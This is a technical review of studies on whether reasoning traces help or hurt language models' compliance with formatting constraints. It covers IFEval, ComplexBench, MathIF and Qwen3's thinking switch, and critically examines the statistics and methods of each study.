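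Self-reflection improved 11 of the 14 models on IFEval compared with reasoning alone, and six of them scored higher than they had without reasoning. It made the two smallest general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, about 5 points worse, probably because they were poor at judging their own answers. On ComplexBench, it lowered the scores of 10 models, including DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 71.1% to 65.2%. A second pass also takes extra computation. The researchers didn't test self-reflection on direct answers, so it's unclear whether the gains on IFEval needed the initial reasoning. A model might do just as well by answering directly and then checking its draft, which would fit Vasileva's finding that checking helped more than planning.

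Letting models choose whether to reason worked poorly on IFEval because they chose to reason too often. They did so on most of the prompts where reasoning helped, but also on many where it didn't. Three Llama models scored exactly what they had scored with reasoning every time, as they would if they had always chosen to reason. Mixtral scored 33.1% when given the choice, although its direct answers scored 53.0% and its reasoned answers 56.4%. It could have scored that low only by repeatedly picking the worse of the two answers, so a technical fault seems more likely.

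The same method did much better on ComplexBench, where it improved all 14 models, though the gains mostly reversed the drop caused by reasoning. GPT-4o mini rose from 60.3% with reasoning to 66.7%, compared with 66.5% without it, and Llama 3.2 1B rose from 26.0% to 36.2%, compared with 36.0%.

The classifier gave the most consistent results, improving 12 models on IFEval compared with reasoning every time. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was typically between 75% and 92%, but this may overstate its usefulness because the training labels count a prompt as suitable for reasoning only if reasoning strictly raises the score, so ties count as "no". If reasoning raised the score on one prompt in ten, a classifier that always output "no" would be 90% accurate and would exactly match the scores without reasoning. The actual scores were close to the scores without reasoning. Only three of the 14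 models scored higher on IFEval with the classifier than without reasoning, and the clearest gain, 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, started from one of the suspiciously low baselines. The classifier also has to be trained separately for each model, so for most of these models it would be simpler never to ask for reasoning on this kind of prompt.

### The length of the reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning was only weakly related to whether reasoning helped or hurt. For 13 models, Li and colleagues correlated the length of the reasoning on each prompt with the change in score it produced, and found correlations from −0.18 to 0.15 on IFEval and from −0.05 to 0.14 on ComplexBench. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation (0.18<sup>2</sup>). This counts against diluted attention as the main cause of the harm, because longer reasoning should dilute attention more.

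The largest negative correlations, −0.18 and −0.16, came from the two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and only on IFEval. With 541 prompts, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so these are probably not due to chance, although both models had very low scores to begin with. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Li and colleagues found that models complied less with constraints attached to mathematics problems when their reasoning was longer.

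A correlation across prompts isn't enough to decide whether to give a model more time to reason. Harder prompts may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, which could hide a benefit from the extra reasoning. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying how much newer models reasoned on the same tasks, and found that more reasoning helped.

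## MathIF: constraints attached to mathematics problems

Reasoning models get much of their training from mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns a reward whatever its format. Fu and colleagues suspected that this makes models worse at following instructions. The three reasoning models they tested scored 12 to 23 points lower on IFEval's strict all-constraints measure than the assistants those models were trained from. For example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, but the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 78.7%.

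IFEval contains few problems of the kind these models had practised, so unfamiliar tasks might explain the drop. Fu and colleagues therefore released MathIF in May 2025, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems. The final version of their paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

MathIF has 420 prompts. Ninety problems come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 90 each come from MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which are generally harder. The other 60 are all the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. For example, a model might have to find the price of a basket of eggs, use no commas and end with "Any other questions?"

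The 15 constraints closely resemble IFEval's and cover length, keywords, language, letter case, commas, bullet points, and fixed beginnings and endings. Most models had probably been trained on such constraints, so MathIF mainly tests whether they still follow familiar ones while solving a hard problem. One program checks compliance, and another compares the final answer with the known solution, even if the response broke a constraint.

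### Scores for 23 models

The researchers tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, nine of which are in the table. All date from spring 2025 or earlier, so they are old by current standards.

| Model | All constraints met | Problems solved without constraints | Problems solved with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 68.1% | 58.6% |
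| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6% | 44.1% | 44.3% |

The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only half the prompts, and 13 of the 23 models did so on less than 30%. With 420 prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The ranking of the Qwen3 models is therefore uncertain, and the 4B model may have done as well as the 32B one by chance.

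In Fu and colleagues' table of 23 models, the models that solve more problems without constraints also tend to have higher all-constraints pass rates. The correlation is about 0.77, presumably because better-trained models are better at both. This comparison between models runs counter to the paper's statement that models which reason more effectively often struggle to comply. If better reasoning does reduce compliance, the drop has to appear within a single model, when it gets more training in reasoning or reasons for longer.

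Qwen3-14B met every constraint more often on prompts with three constraints (47.9%) than on prompts with two (40.7%), though less often than on prompts with one (63.6%). Its soft accuracy, the average share of constraints met per prompt, rose from 63.6% with one constraint to 76.9% with three. The researchers suggest that extra constraints may help a model follow each one. But the three-constraint prompts reuse only 15 combinations, each about nine times, so it seems more likely that a few easy combinations raised the score.

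Later papers have used MathIF mostly to test training methods on small open models, so their results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, the best model without the paper's additional training was the 14-billion-parameter reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi 4, which met 79.1% of constraints in its final answers. Qwen3-14B met 73.0%. These are loose per-constraint rates that leave out the GSM8K problems, so they can't be compared with the 50.7% above.

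### Correct answers and compliant answers

Adding constraints lowered the share of problems solved for 21 of the 23 models, by between 1 and 23 points. Some drops, such as Qwen3-32B's 2.6 points, are too small to trust individually, but the overall decline is clear. Models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost the most, and Fu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to supervised fine-tuning. However, s1-32B, which also had only supervised fine-tuning, lost just 1.9 points.

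Some of the missing solutions may be correct answers in the wrong format. MathIF's prompts ask for the final answer inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, which is in lower case. A model that has to write entirely in capitals must either break the constraint or capitalize the command, in which case the grader may fail to find the answer. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, replaced MathIF's letter-case checks with ones that allow for LaTeX. In their training data, they also avoided banning commas when the correct answer contained one. Fu and colleagues reviewed MathIF's prompts by hand for contradictions, but a conflict between a constraint and the answer's notation is easy to miss.

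Formatting trouble could also explain a result that surprised the researchers. In the four models they examined, constraints reduced correctness by a larger proportion on GSM8K than on the AIME problems, even though a constraint such as a ban on commas should hardly make GSM8K's school arithmetic harder.

The other evidence for a trade-off comes from four of the weaker models. Fu and colleagues sorted these models' responses by whether they solved the problem and whether they met every constraint. Responses that did both were rarer than either those that only solved the problem or those that only met the constraints. The researchers conclude that models often sacrifice one goal for the other.

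That conclusion doesn't follow, because two uncommon outcomes rarely coincide even when they are independent. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and met all constraints on 27.9% of the prompts. If the two were independent, 9.0% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 23.2% only correct and 18.9% only compliant. The same calculation gives the same order for both DeepSeek-R1 models in the group. Only for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B does independence predict slightly more responses that do both (7.0%) than responses that only comply (6.5%).

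Yamashita and colleagues report that, with thinking on, Qwen3-0.6B solved 25.0% of the problems, complied with the constraints on 25.2% of the prompts and did both on 6.2%. If solving and complying were independent, the model would do both on 6.3%, so the rarity of such responses is not evidence of a conflict between the two. A conflict could still be masked, because easy problems favour both kinds of success and a response that never finished its reasoning trace counted as a failure on both.

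### Training for mathematics

A more direct way to look for a trade-off is to train a model to reason and measure its compliance before and after. Fu and colleagues did this with four base models. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collected QwQ-32B's solutions to a public set of mathematics problems and kept 18,000 correct ones with at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning. One group of models was trained only to imitate these solutions, and a second group was then also trained by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for correct answers. A third group received only RL, and a fourth received RL with an added reward of 0.1 for putting special markers around its reasoning.

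In each cell below, the first number is the share of MathIF prompts on which the model met every constraint, and the second is its average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL only, with marker bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
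| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

Mathematics scores rose in 15 of the 16 trained models, and compliance fell in 15 of them. Most of the falls are tiny. At these low rates, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, and training never lowered the scores of three of the four base models by much more than that. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly got worse on this measure, falling from 16.0% to 7.9% after SFT and to 10.5% after RL alone. Soft accuracy shows one more clear fall, from 27.3% to 20.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT and RL. The 15 falls share only four baselines, so one baseline score that was high by chance could produce four apparent declines.

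Base models are poor evidence of a decline in following constraints, because they follow few to begin with. Some of their successes are presumably accidental, such as a short answer that happens to contain no commas. The IFEval comparisons that led to MathIF are better evidence, since the assistants in them started at 80% to 90%. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports a similar gap between an assistant (70%) and its reasoning counterpart (55%).

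Even there, the long reasoning may not be the cause. Further training on thousands of examples without constraints could make an assistant lose some of its ability to obey constraints, whether or not the examples contained long reasoning. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same assistant on short solutions to the same problems. If compliance fell just as far, long reasoning would not be the cause.

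The checker may also count some reasoning as part of the answer. Fu and colleagues found that models that don't mark off their reasoning generally complied less than others of similar size. This might be why Qwen2.5-7B kept more of its compliance when it was rewarded for using the markers than without that reward (14.5% against 10.5%), although the difference is slightly under two standard errors.

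### Rewarding correctness and compliance together

The training in these experiments did not reward models for obeying constraints. Yamashita and colleagues instead added constraints to about 7,000 mathematics problems and rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for both obeying them and solving the problems. Their simplest successful reward was the fraction of checks passed, with a correct answer counting as one check. With thinking on, this raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 25.2% to 70.5%, the share of problems solved from 25.0% to 38.8%, and the share of responses that did both from 6.2% to 30.7%.

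The researchers' own method, POLPO, avoids having to weigh correctness against constraints. It ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more. If the constraint forbids commas, a correct answer with commas and a wrong answer without them are therefore left unranked, while a correct answer without commas ranks above both. POLPO scored 33.8% on the joint measure, about 3 points above the simpler reward, a difference of roughly one standard error.

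These gains are large, but the model was trained on 14 of MathIF's 15 constraint types. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to finish its reasoning traces, because responses with unfinished traces scored zero throughout. The experiment does show that compliance can increase without reducing the number of correct answers.

Several other methods seem to avoid the trade-off. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved compliance while maintaining reasoning performance, and *PARIF* (2026) reports that training aimed at both abilities improved results on six instruction-following benchmarks. *RAIN-Merging* combines the weights of a reasoning model and an assistant without ordinary training. The merged model recovered about half of the gap on IFEval and scored 4 points higher than the reasoning model on mathematics. The IFEval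 gain may overstate the improvement, because the method uses examples built from IFEval's prompts, but the model also gained about 3 points on each of InFoBench and ComplexBench.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* later tested models on MathIF with two small sets of added weights, one for writing the reasoning trace and one for writing the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the added weights raised the share of constraints met in final answers from 59.9% to 76.4% but lowered the share of problems solved from 41.0% to 22.9%. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi 4 model, both shares fell, from 79.1% to 66.2% for constraints and from 40.7% to 25.8% for problems. Because Phi 4 solved fewer problems even though it also met fewer constraints, the small training set is a more plausible cause of the lost correctness than a trade-off with compliance.

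### Longer traces and compliance

Fu and colleagues also tested whether long reasoning lowers compliance. They grouped three models' responses into six bins by the length of the reasoning trace. Both the all-constraints rate and soft accuracy declined from the shortest traces to the longest.

Differences in problem difficulty could explain the lower compliance on longer traces, even if length itself had no effect. Qwen3-32B met all constraints on 73.3% of the GSM8K prompts but only 18.3% of the AIME ones, and competition problems like AIME's usually need much longer traces. Suppose a model complied 70% of the time on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, regardless of how long it reasoned. The bins with short traces would contain mostly easy problems and score near 70%, while the bins with long traces would score near 20%. Comparing long and short traces for the same problem would have reduced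 this confound.

Each response is also limited to 16,384 tokens. A model that uses them all while reasoning never writes an answer, so it can't end with the required phrase or include the required bullet points. A higher limit might fix such failures.

The second experiment does keep the problems fixed. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, the researchers appended "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of interruptions rose from two to eight. This is better evidence that extra reasoning can hurt, but it comes from one small model and the 90 GSM8K prompts, where the standard error of a score may be as high as 5 points. Making a model recheck a school problem it had already finished is also quite different from letting it work longer on a hard one.

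In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same model further with reinforcement learning, using different caps on response length. Responses over the cap received no reward, so a low cap encouraged short reasoning.

| Cap during training | All constraints met | Soft accuracy | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
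| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Soft accuracy falls at every step as the cap rises, but the all-constraints rate goes up slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, so the decline in compliance is less consistent than Fu and colleagues describe. The largest difference in the all-constraints rate, 4.8 points between the lowest cap and the highest, is about 1.9 standard errors, and no trained model differs from the starting one by more than 2.9 points. The effect on mathematics is much clearer, since the lowest cap reduced scores by more than 7 points.

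Together, these experiments make it plausible that longer reasoning reduced compliance in some small models from early 2025. They don't show that this is true of reasoning models in general, and the ComplexIF results for newer models suggest the opposite.

### The distance hypothesis

Long reasoning might make a model worse at following a constraint because it separates the constraint from the answer. If the user bans commas and the model reasons for 5,000 tokens, the ban is at least 5,000 tokens back when the model begins its answer. Fu and colleagues suggest that this distance weakens the model's attention to the constraint. Li and colleagues tested this idea by measuring attention.

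To test the effect of distance, the researchers added "Wait" and repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning trace, so that it was close to the answer. Qwen3-32B's all-constraints pass rate rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, far more than sampling error can explain. The share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors.

The weaker models gained much less compliance and lost more correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7%, which may be due to chance, while its correctness fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose by less than a point, and the share of problems it solved dropped from 51.9% to 30.0%. A smaller distance evidently isn't enough to make every model comply. The interruption may have reduced correctness by leading models to reopen problems they had already solved.

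Repeating the constraint just before the model needs it reduces its distance from the answer, but also mentions it a second time and singles it out from the rest of the prompt. A control could repeat the constraint at the beginning of the trace instead, which would add the same reminder but far from the answer. If that worked equally well, distance would matter little.

### Writing the constraint at the start of the trace

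An earlier paper, *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (March 2025), introduced a very similar method, which inserts text into a model's reasoning trace. For a request that bans commas, another language model first writes a reminder, "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." A program rewrites it in the first person, as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and places it at the start of the trace. The reasoning model then continues as if it had written the sentence itself.

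On IFEval, this raised the all-constraints pass rate of all four models in the main comparison without any training. The rate rose by 5.7, 5.0 and 6.7 points for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but a real improvement is likely because all four models gained.

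Most of the improvement may come from the reminder itself. For the 32B model, adding the reminder to the user's prompt raised the score by almost 5 points, compared with 6.7 points for inserting it into the trace. The 1.9-point difference is within sampling error. Using both gave the best reported results, 77.6% for the 32B model and 82.4% for QwQ-32B.

Where insertions work best also counts against distance as the main explanation. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* compared insertions at the start of the trace, at the end, and after words such as "wait", and found that the start worked best. If distance were the main problem, insertions at the end should have worked best. The comparison isn't decisive for constraints, because the study also covered other kinds of task, but it suggests that a model benefits from seeing the constraint while it works out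 what to write.

IFEval doesn't score how well a response does the underlying task, so these results don't show whether the insertion lowers accuracy, as repetition did on MathIF. Running both methods on MathIF with the same models would test this and compare the two positions directly.

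## The same model with thinking on and off

In June 2026, Senthil Kumar's *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* tested models whose thinking mode users can switch on or off, giving each model the same IFEval prompts both ways. This is a cleaner test than the earlier comparisons, because Li and colleagues' step-by-step instruction changed the prompt and the answer format along with the reasoning, and comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary assistant also compares two kinds of training.

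The main experiment used five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The software that formats each request turns thinking on or off. With thinking on, the formatted text stops where the model's turn begins, and the model starts by writing a trace. With thinking off, the software adds an empty trace, and the model goes straight to its answer. The weights stay the same, and the two inputs differ only by the few tokens of the empty trace.

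Senthil Kumar removed the traces and scored only the answers, using IFEval's strict checks. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a configuration of another test suite that also checks the trace, so when commas are forbidden, a comma in the reasoning counts against the answer even if the answer has none.

The switch isn't a perfect control, because the developers trained the two modes on different data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes thinking examples drawn from mathematics, code, logic and science problems, and non-thinking examples that also covered instruction following and creative writing. A difference between the modes may therefore come from this training as well as from the reasoning. Turning thinking off doesn't remove all reasoning either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models trained in both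 modes wrote much longer direct answers than models trained only to answer directly, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode as "a softened form of thinking". The difference between the modes is therefore probably smaller than the difference between reasoning and not reasoning at all.

### Small averages, many changed results

The table shows the all-constraints pass rate for the Qwen3 models and four Hunyuan models from Tencent. "Rescued" prompts failed with thinking off and passed with it on, and "spoiled" prompts did the reverse.

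| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | −3.5 | 45 | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | −2.4 | 30 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | −1.3 | 28 | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | −0.6 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | −2.2 | 25 | 37 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | +1.7 | 71 | 61 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | +3.3 | 68 | 49 |
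| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.0 | 64 | 63 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.5 | 56 | 46 |

(The counts follow from the paper's percentages. For Hunyuan, they differ from the changes in score by one or two prompts.)

All five Qwen3 models did worse with thinking on, while three of the four Hunyuan models did better. None of these changes is large enough to be convincing on its own. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B passed 28 of the 541 prompts that it had failed with thinking off, but failed 35 that it had passed, a net loss of 7. If each of those 63 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net result would have a standard error of √63, or about 8 prompts. Even the largest change, a net loss of 19 prompts for Qwen3-1.7B, is slightly under two standard errors for that model.

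Turning thinking on or off changed the results on individual prompts far more than it changed the averages. Results changed on 10% to 20% of prompts for the Qwen3 models and on 19% to 24% for the Hunyuan models. Senthil Kumar concludes that thinking changes which constraints a model satisfies more than how many.

The results for some prompts would probably have changed even without switching thinking on or off, since Qwen3-8B was inconsistent when Dong and colleagues repeated the same prompt. To find out how many changes thinking caused, an experimenter would have to check how often two runs in the same mode disagree.

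### Higher scores in Qwen's own tests

Qwen's developers, Yang and colleagues, got the opposite result on the same measure. All eight Qwen3 models they tested scored higher with thinking on, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 85.0% with thinking and 83.0% without.

Different decoding methods may explain the conflict. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, tells users not to do this in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause "endless repetitions". Yang and colleagues sampled with some randomness and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Whether thinking helped or harmed a newer Qwen model on ComplexIF also depended on whether it used greedy decoding or sampling.

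Across the five sizes that both studies tested, Senthil Kumar's scores are 6 to 8 points lower than Qwen's with thinking off and 9 to 14 points lower with it on. Something in the setup lowered both scores, but it lowered the thinking scores more, enough to turn a small gain from thinking into a small loss. The models may have run out of tokens while thinking. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also found that thinking lowered Qwen3's IFEval scores, and attributes the drop mostly to models reaching the token limit before answering.

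Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 comparison with two other random seeds, and the differences between modes varied by at most 0.55 points. Greedy decoding makes no random choices for a seed to change, so this check does little to address the problem. The average loss is therefore weak evidence that thinking makes Qwen3 less compliant under the settings its developers recommend.

### Planning and precision constraints

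To see which constraints changed, Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups according to how the five Qwen3 models did on them.

| Group | Types | Examples | Change with thinking, Qwen3 | Change with thinking, Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | At least 300 words; the letter "i" fewer than six times; a set number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | 9 | No commas; only capital letters; an exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
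| Neutral | 11 | Valid JSON; given keywords; a set number of paragraphs | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The changes are in percentage points. The Qwen3 figures pool all constraints, while the Hunyuan figures weight each constraint type equally, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable between the two.

Planning constraints require the model to count something or coordinate parts of the answer. For example, a model can use its reasoning trace to divide 300 words between two poems. Precision constraints require an exact form, often throughout the answer, so one stray comma or lower-case letter breaks them. Planning helps little with these because the rule is already simple and the hard part is applying it without a mistake.

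The Qwen3 results can't confirm this explanation, because they were used to define the groups. Constraint types that got worse were labeled "precision", and types that improved or held steady and seemed to need planning were labeled "planning". The labels also don't fit every type. Writing a set number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points involves counting and structure, yet all three types are in the neutral group. Repeating the user's request is in the precision group, although it requires copying a long passage rather than controlling a small detail.

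The Hunyuan models provide a test of the groups because Senthil Kumar fixed them before applying them to those models. In all four models, thinking improved compliance with planning constraints and reduced it with precision constraints, even though thinking raised most of their overall scores. The differences between the two groups were also large, from 20 to 30 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A flaw common to all the runs is harder to rule out, because the Hunyuan models used greedy decoding too.

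Li and colleagues' prompting results only partly fit the grouping. Step-by-step reasoning helped with letter counts, which are classed here as a planning constraint. But it also helped with putting quotation marks around a whole response, and performance on that constraint got worse with built-in thinking.

### Longer answers

A longer answer gives a model more chances to break a precision constraint. If a model wrote a forbidden comma in 1% of its sentences, independently, a 10-sentence answer would comply 90% of the time and a 30-sentence answer 74%. Thinking might therefore reduce compliance simply by making answers longer.

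To test this, Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length. The table shows how many points the five Qwen3 models, taken together, gained or lost with thinking on.

| Maximum difference in length | Pairs kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

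Matching the lengths removes most of the precision loss but little of the planning gain. The matched figures have no margins of error, so it's hard to tell whether the remaining loss of about 2 points is real. Matching also isn't a fully fair control, as Senthil Kumar acknowledges, because it discards the pairs in which thinking changed the length most. A mistake can also cause a difference in length, as when a model leaves out the request it was supposed to repeat.

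The loss can't be mainly due to a general tendency to write more. With thinking on, the median answer was 16 words longer in the 1.7B model but 2 to 9 words shorter in the four larger ones. The mean was 11 to 67 words longer in every model, so a few answers must have become very long. If 58% of precision pairs had similar lengths, as 58% of all pairs did, the average loss in the other 42% was about 18 points.

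Unfinished traces could produce this pattern. For a later experiment, Senthil Kumar describes a program that removes traces by deleting only the text between a start marker and an end marker. If a model got stuck in a loop and never wrote the end marker, the checker would receive the whole trace as the answer. Thousands of words of ordinary reasoning would almost certainly contain commas and lower-case letters, and they wouldn't end with the required phrase.

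Some evidence suggests that many traces were faulty. An analysis in the paper's appendix covers the 3,868 of 4,170 constraints for which Qwen3 produced "valid thinking traces", which leaves out 7%. If unfinished traces caused 7% of precision constraints to fail, and nearly all of those would otherwise have passed, that alone would lower the pass rate by 6 to 7 points, about as much of the loss as length matching removes. This is a guess, because the missing traces may have had some other fault. Counting the unfinished traces, or repeating the test with Qwen's recommended settings, would settle it.

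Longer traces were not generally associated with lower compliance. The correlation between trace length and success was −0.10 for planning constraints, +0.18 for precision constraints and +0.02 for neutral ones. Like Li and colleagues' correlations, these mix the effect of length with that of prompt difficulty.

### Discussing a constraint and meeting it

A model might break a constraint because it ignored the constraint while thinking. Senthil Kumar tested this with a cross-encoder, a small model trained to rate how well a passage matches a search query. The cross-encoder compared a description of the constraint with overlapping sections of the reasoning trace, and the highest rating was used as the trace's relevance score. In 49 of 50 random cases, a trace scored higher with its own constraint than with one from another example, so the scores did respond to the right constraint.

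A trace's relevance barely predicted compliance, with correlations averaging 0.15 for neutral constraints, 0.02 for planning constraints and −0.05 for precision constraints. Across the five models, 39 planning constraints were met only with thinking off, and 73 only with thinking on. Traces for the 39 had the highest average relevance of any planning group, 2.82 compared with 1.28 for the 73. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap: a model can plan for a constraint in its trace without carrying out the plan in its answer.

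In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems about dyed hair with at least 300 words in total. It planned 150 words for each poem in its trace and ended its answer with "Word count: 300". The checker counted 247 words. This fits an execution gap, since the plan was sound but the model didn't write enough.

The other example is less convincing. Qwen3-4B had to write an evaluation form for an employee named Clarissa, using the letter "i" fewer than six times. The model discussed this limit at length in its trace and ended its answer by claiming five uses, but the checker counted 69. The plan in the trace was itself wrong. The model found an "i" in "Teamwork", which has none, and counted only one in "Proficiency in tasks", which has three. It also planned headings without allowing for the text beneath them.

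The relevance score can't separate these two kinds of failure because it measures whether a passage is about the constraint, not whether its reasoning is correct. A trace with fifty wrong counts of a letter may score higher than one with a single correct count. Harder constraints may also lead to more discussion in the trace, which would hide any benefit from that discussion.

The correlation also depends on the measure used. For precision constraints, it was −0.05 with the cross-encoder but +0.21 with cosine similarity, a simpler measure that compares numerical summaries of the two texts. The measures also give different results for when models consider the constraint. The most relevant passage was usually in the first third of the trace according to the cross-encoder, but in the last third according to cosine similarity. The low correlations show that a model can mention a constraint and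 still fail to meet it, but they are weak evidence about why models fail.

### Activation patching

The last experiment used activation patching to look for the cause of the changed results inside the network. As a network processes text, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies some of these from one run into another to find out what information they carry.

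*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter records the activations from the first prompt, then reruns the second, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the recorded one. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information lies elsewhere.

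Senthil Kumar applied activation patching to 156 precision constraints that models met only with thinking off and 59 planning constraints that they met only with thinking on. Each patch took activations recorded while the model read the prompt in the successful mode and inserted them into the failing mode. It replaced one component of one layer, either the attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, or the MLP, which processes each token separately. The model then wrote a complete new response, and the patch counted as a restoration if that response met the constraint.

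| Model | Planning: average restored | Precision: average restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 43% |

Of the precision constraints, 52% were restored by at least one patch, compared with only 31% of the planning constraints. Senthil Kumar suggests that the model often has the information it needs for precision constraints once it has read the prompt, while success on planning constraints depends more on computation during the reasoning trace.

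However, the patches should have had almost no effect. These models process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts for the two modes are identical until the off mode adds its empty trace, so their activations before that point should also be identical, apart from tiny rounding errors. The patches replace activations only at those positions. In the Eiffel Tower example, patching works because the prompts differ near the beginning. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) says that patching positions before the first difference is "pointless" in models of this kind.

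The detailed results also suggest that the patches did nothing specific. Success rates for attention and MLP patches differed by at most 1.2 points, and the gap between planning and precision constraints hardly changed from early layers to late ones. When any patch restored a constraint, more than three quarters of the other patches did too. If a particular layer held the missing information, patches to some layers should have worked much better than patches to others.

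The restored constraints may simply be cases where a second run gave a different result. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and all the text after that token may change too. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found reasoning models especially sensitive to such differences.

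This could also explain why precision constraints recovered more often. They were rerun with thinking on, while the planning constraints were rerun with thinking off, and a long trace before the answer gives the response more chances to diverge. A simple control would be to rerun every failed prompt without a patch. If about half of the precision constraints still recovered, the patching results would not show where the model stores information, and many of the "spoiled" prompts would reflect unstable results rather than lasting effects of thinking.

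### Larger models and other benchmarks

Senthil Kumar tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but used patching only on those with up to 14 billion. There was no steady trend with size, since the 14B model lost less than the 32B one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored about the same on IFEval with thinking (83.4%) as without (83.2%). They didn't report planning and precision constraints separately, so scores on the two could still have moved in opposite directions.

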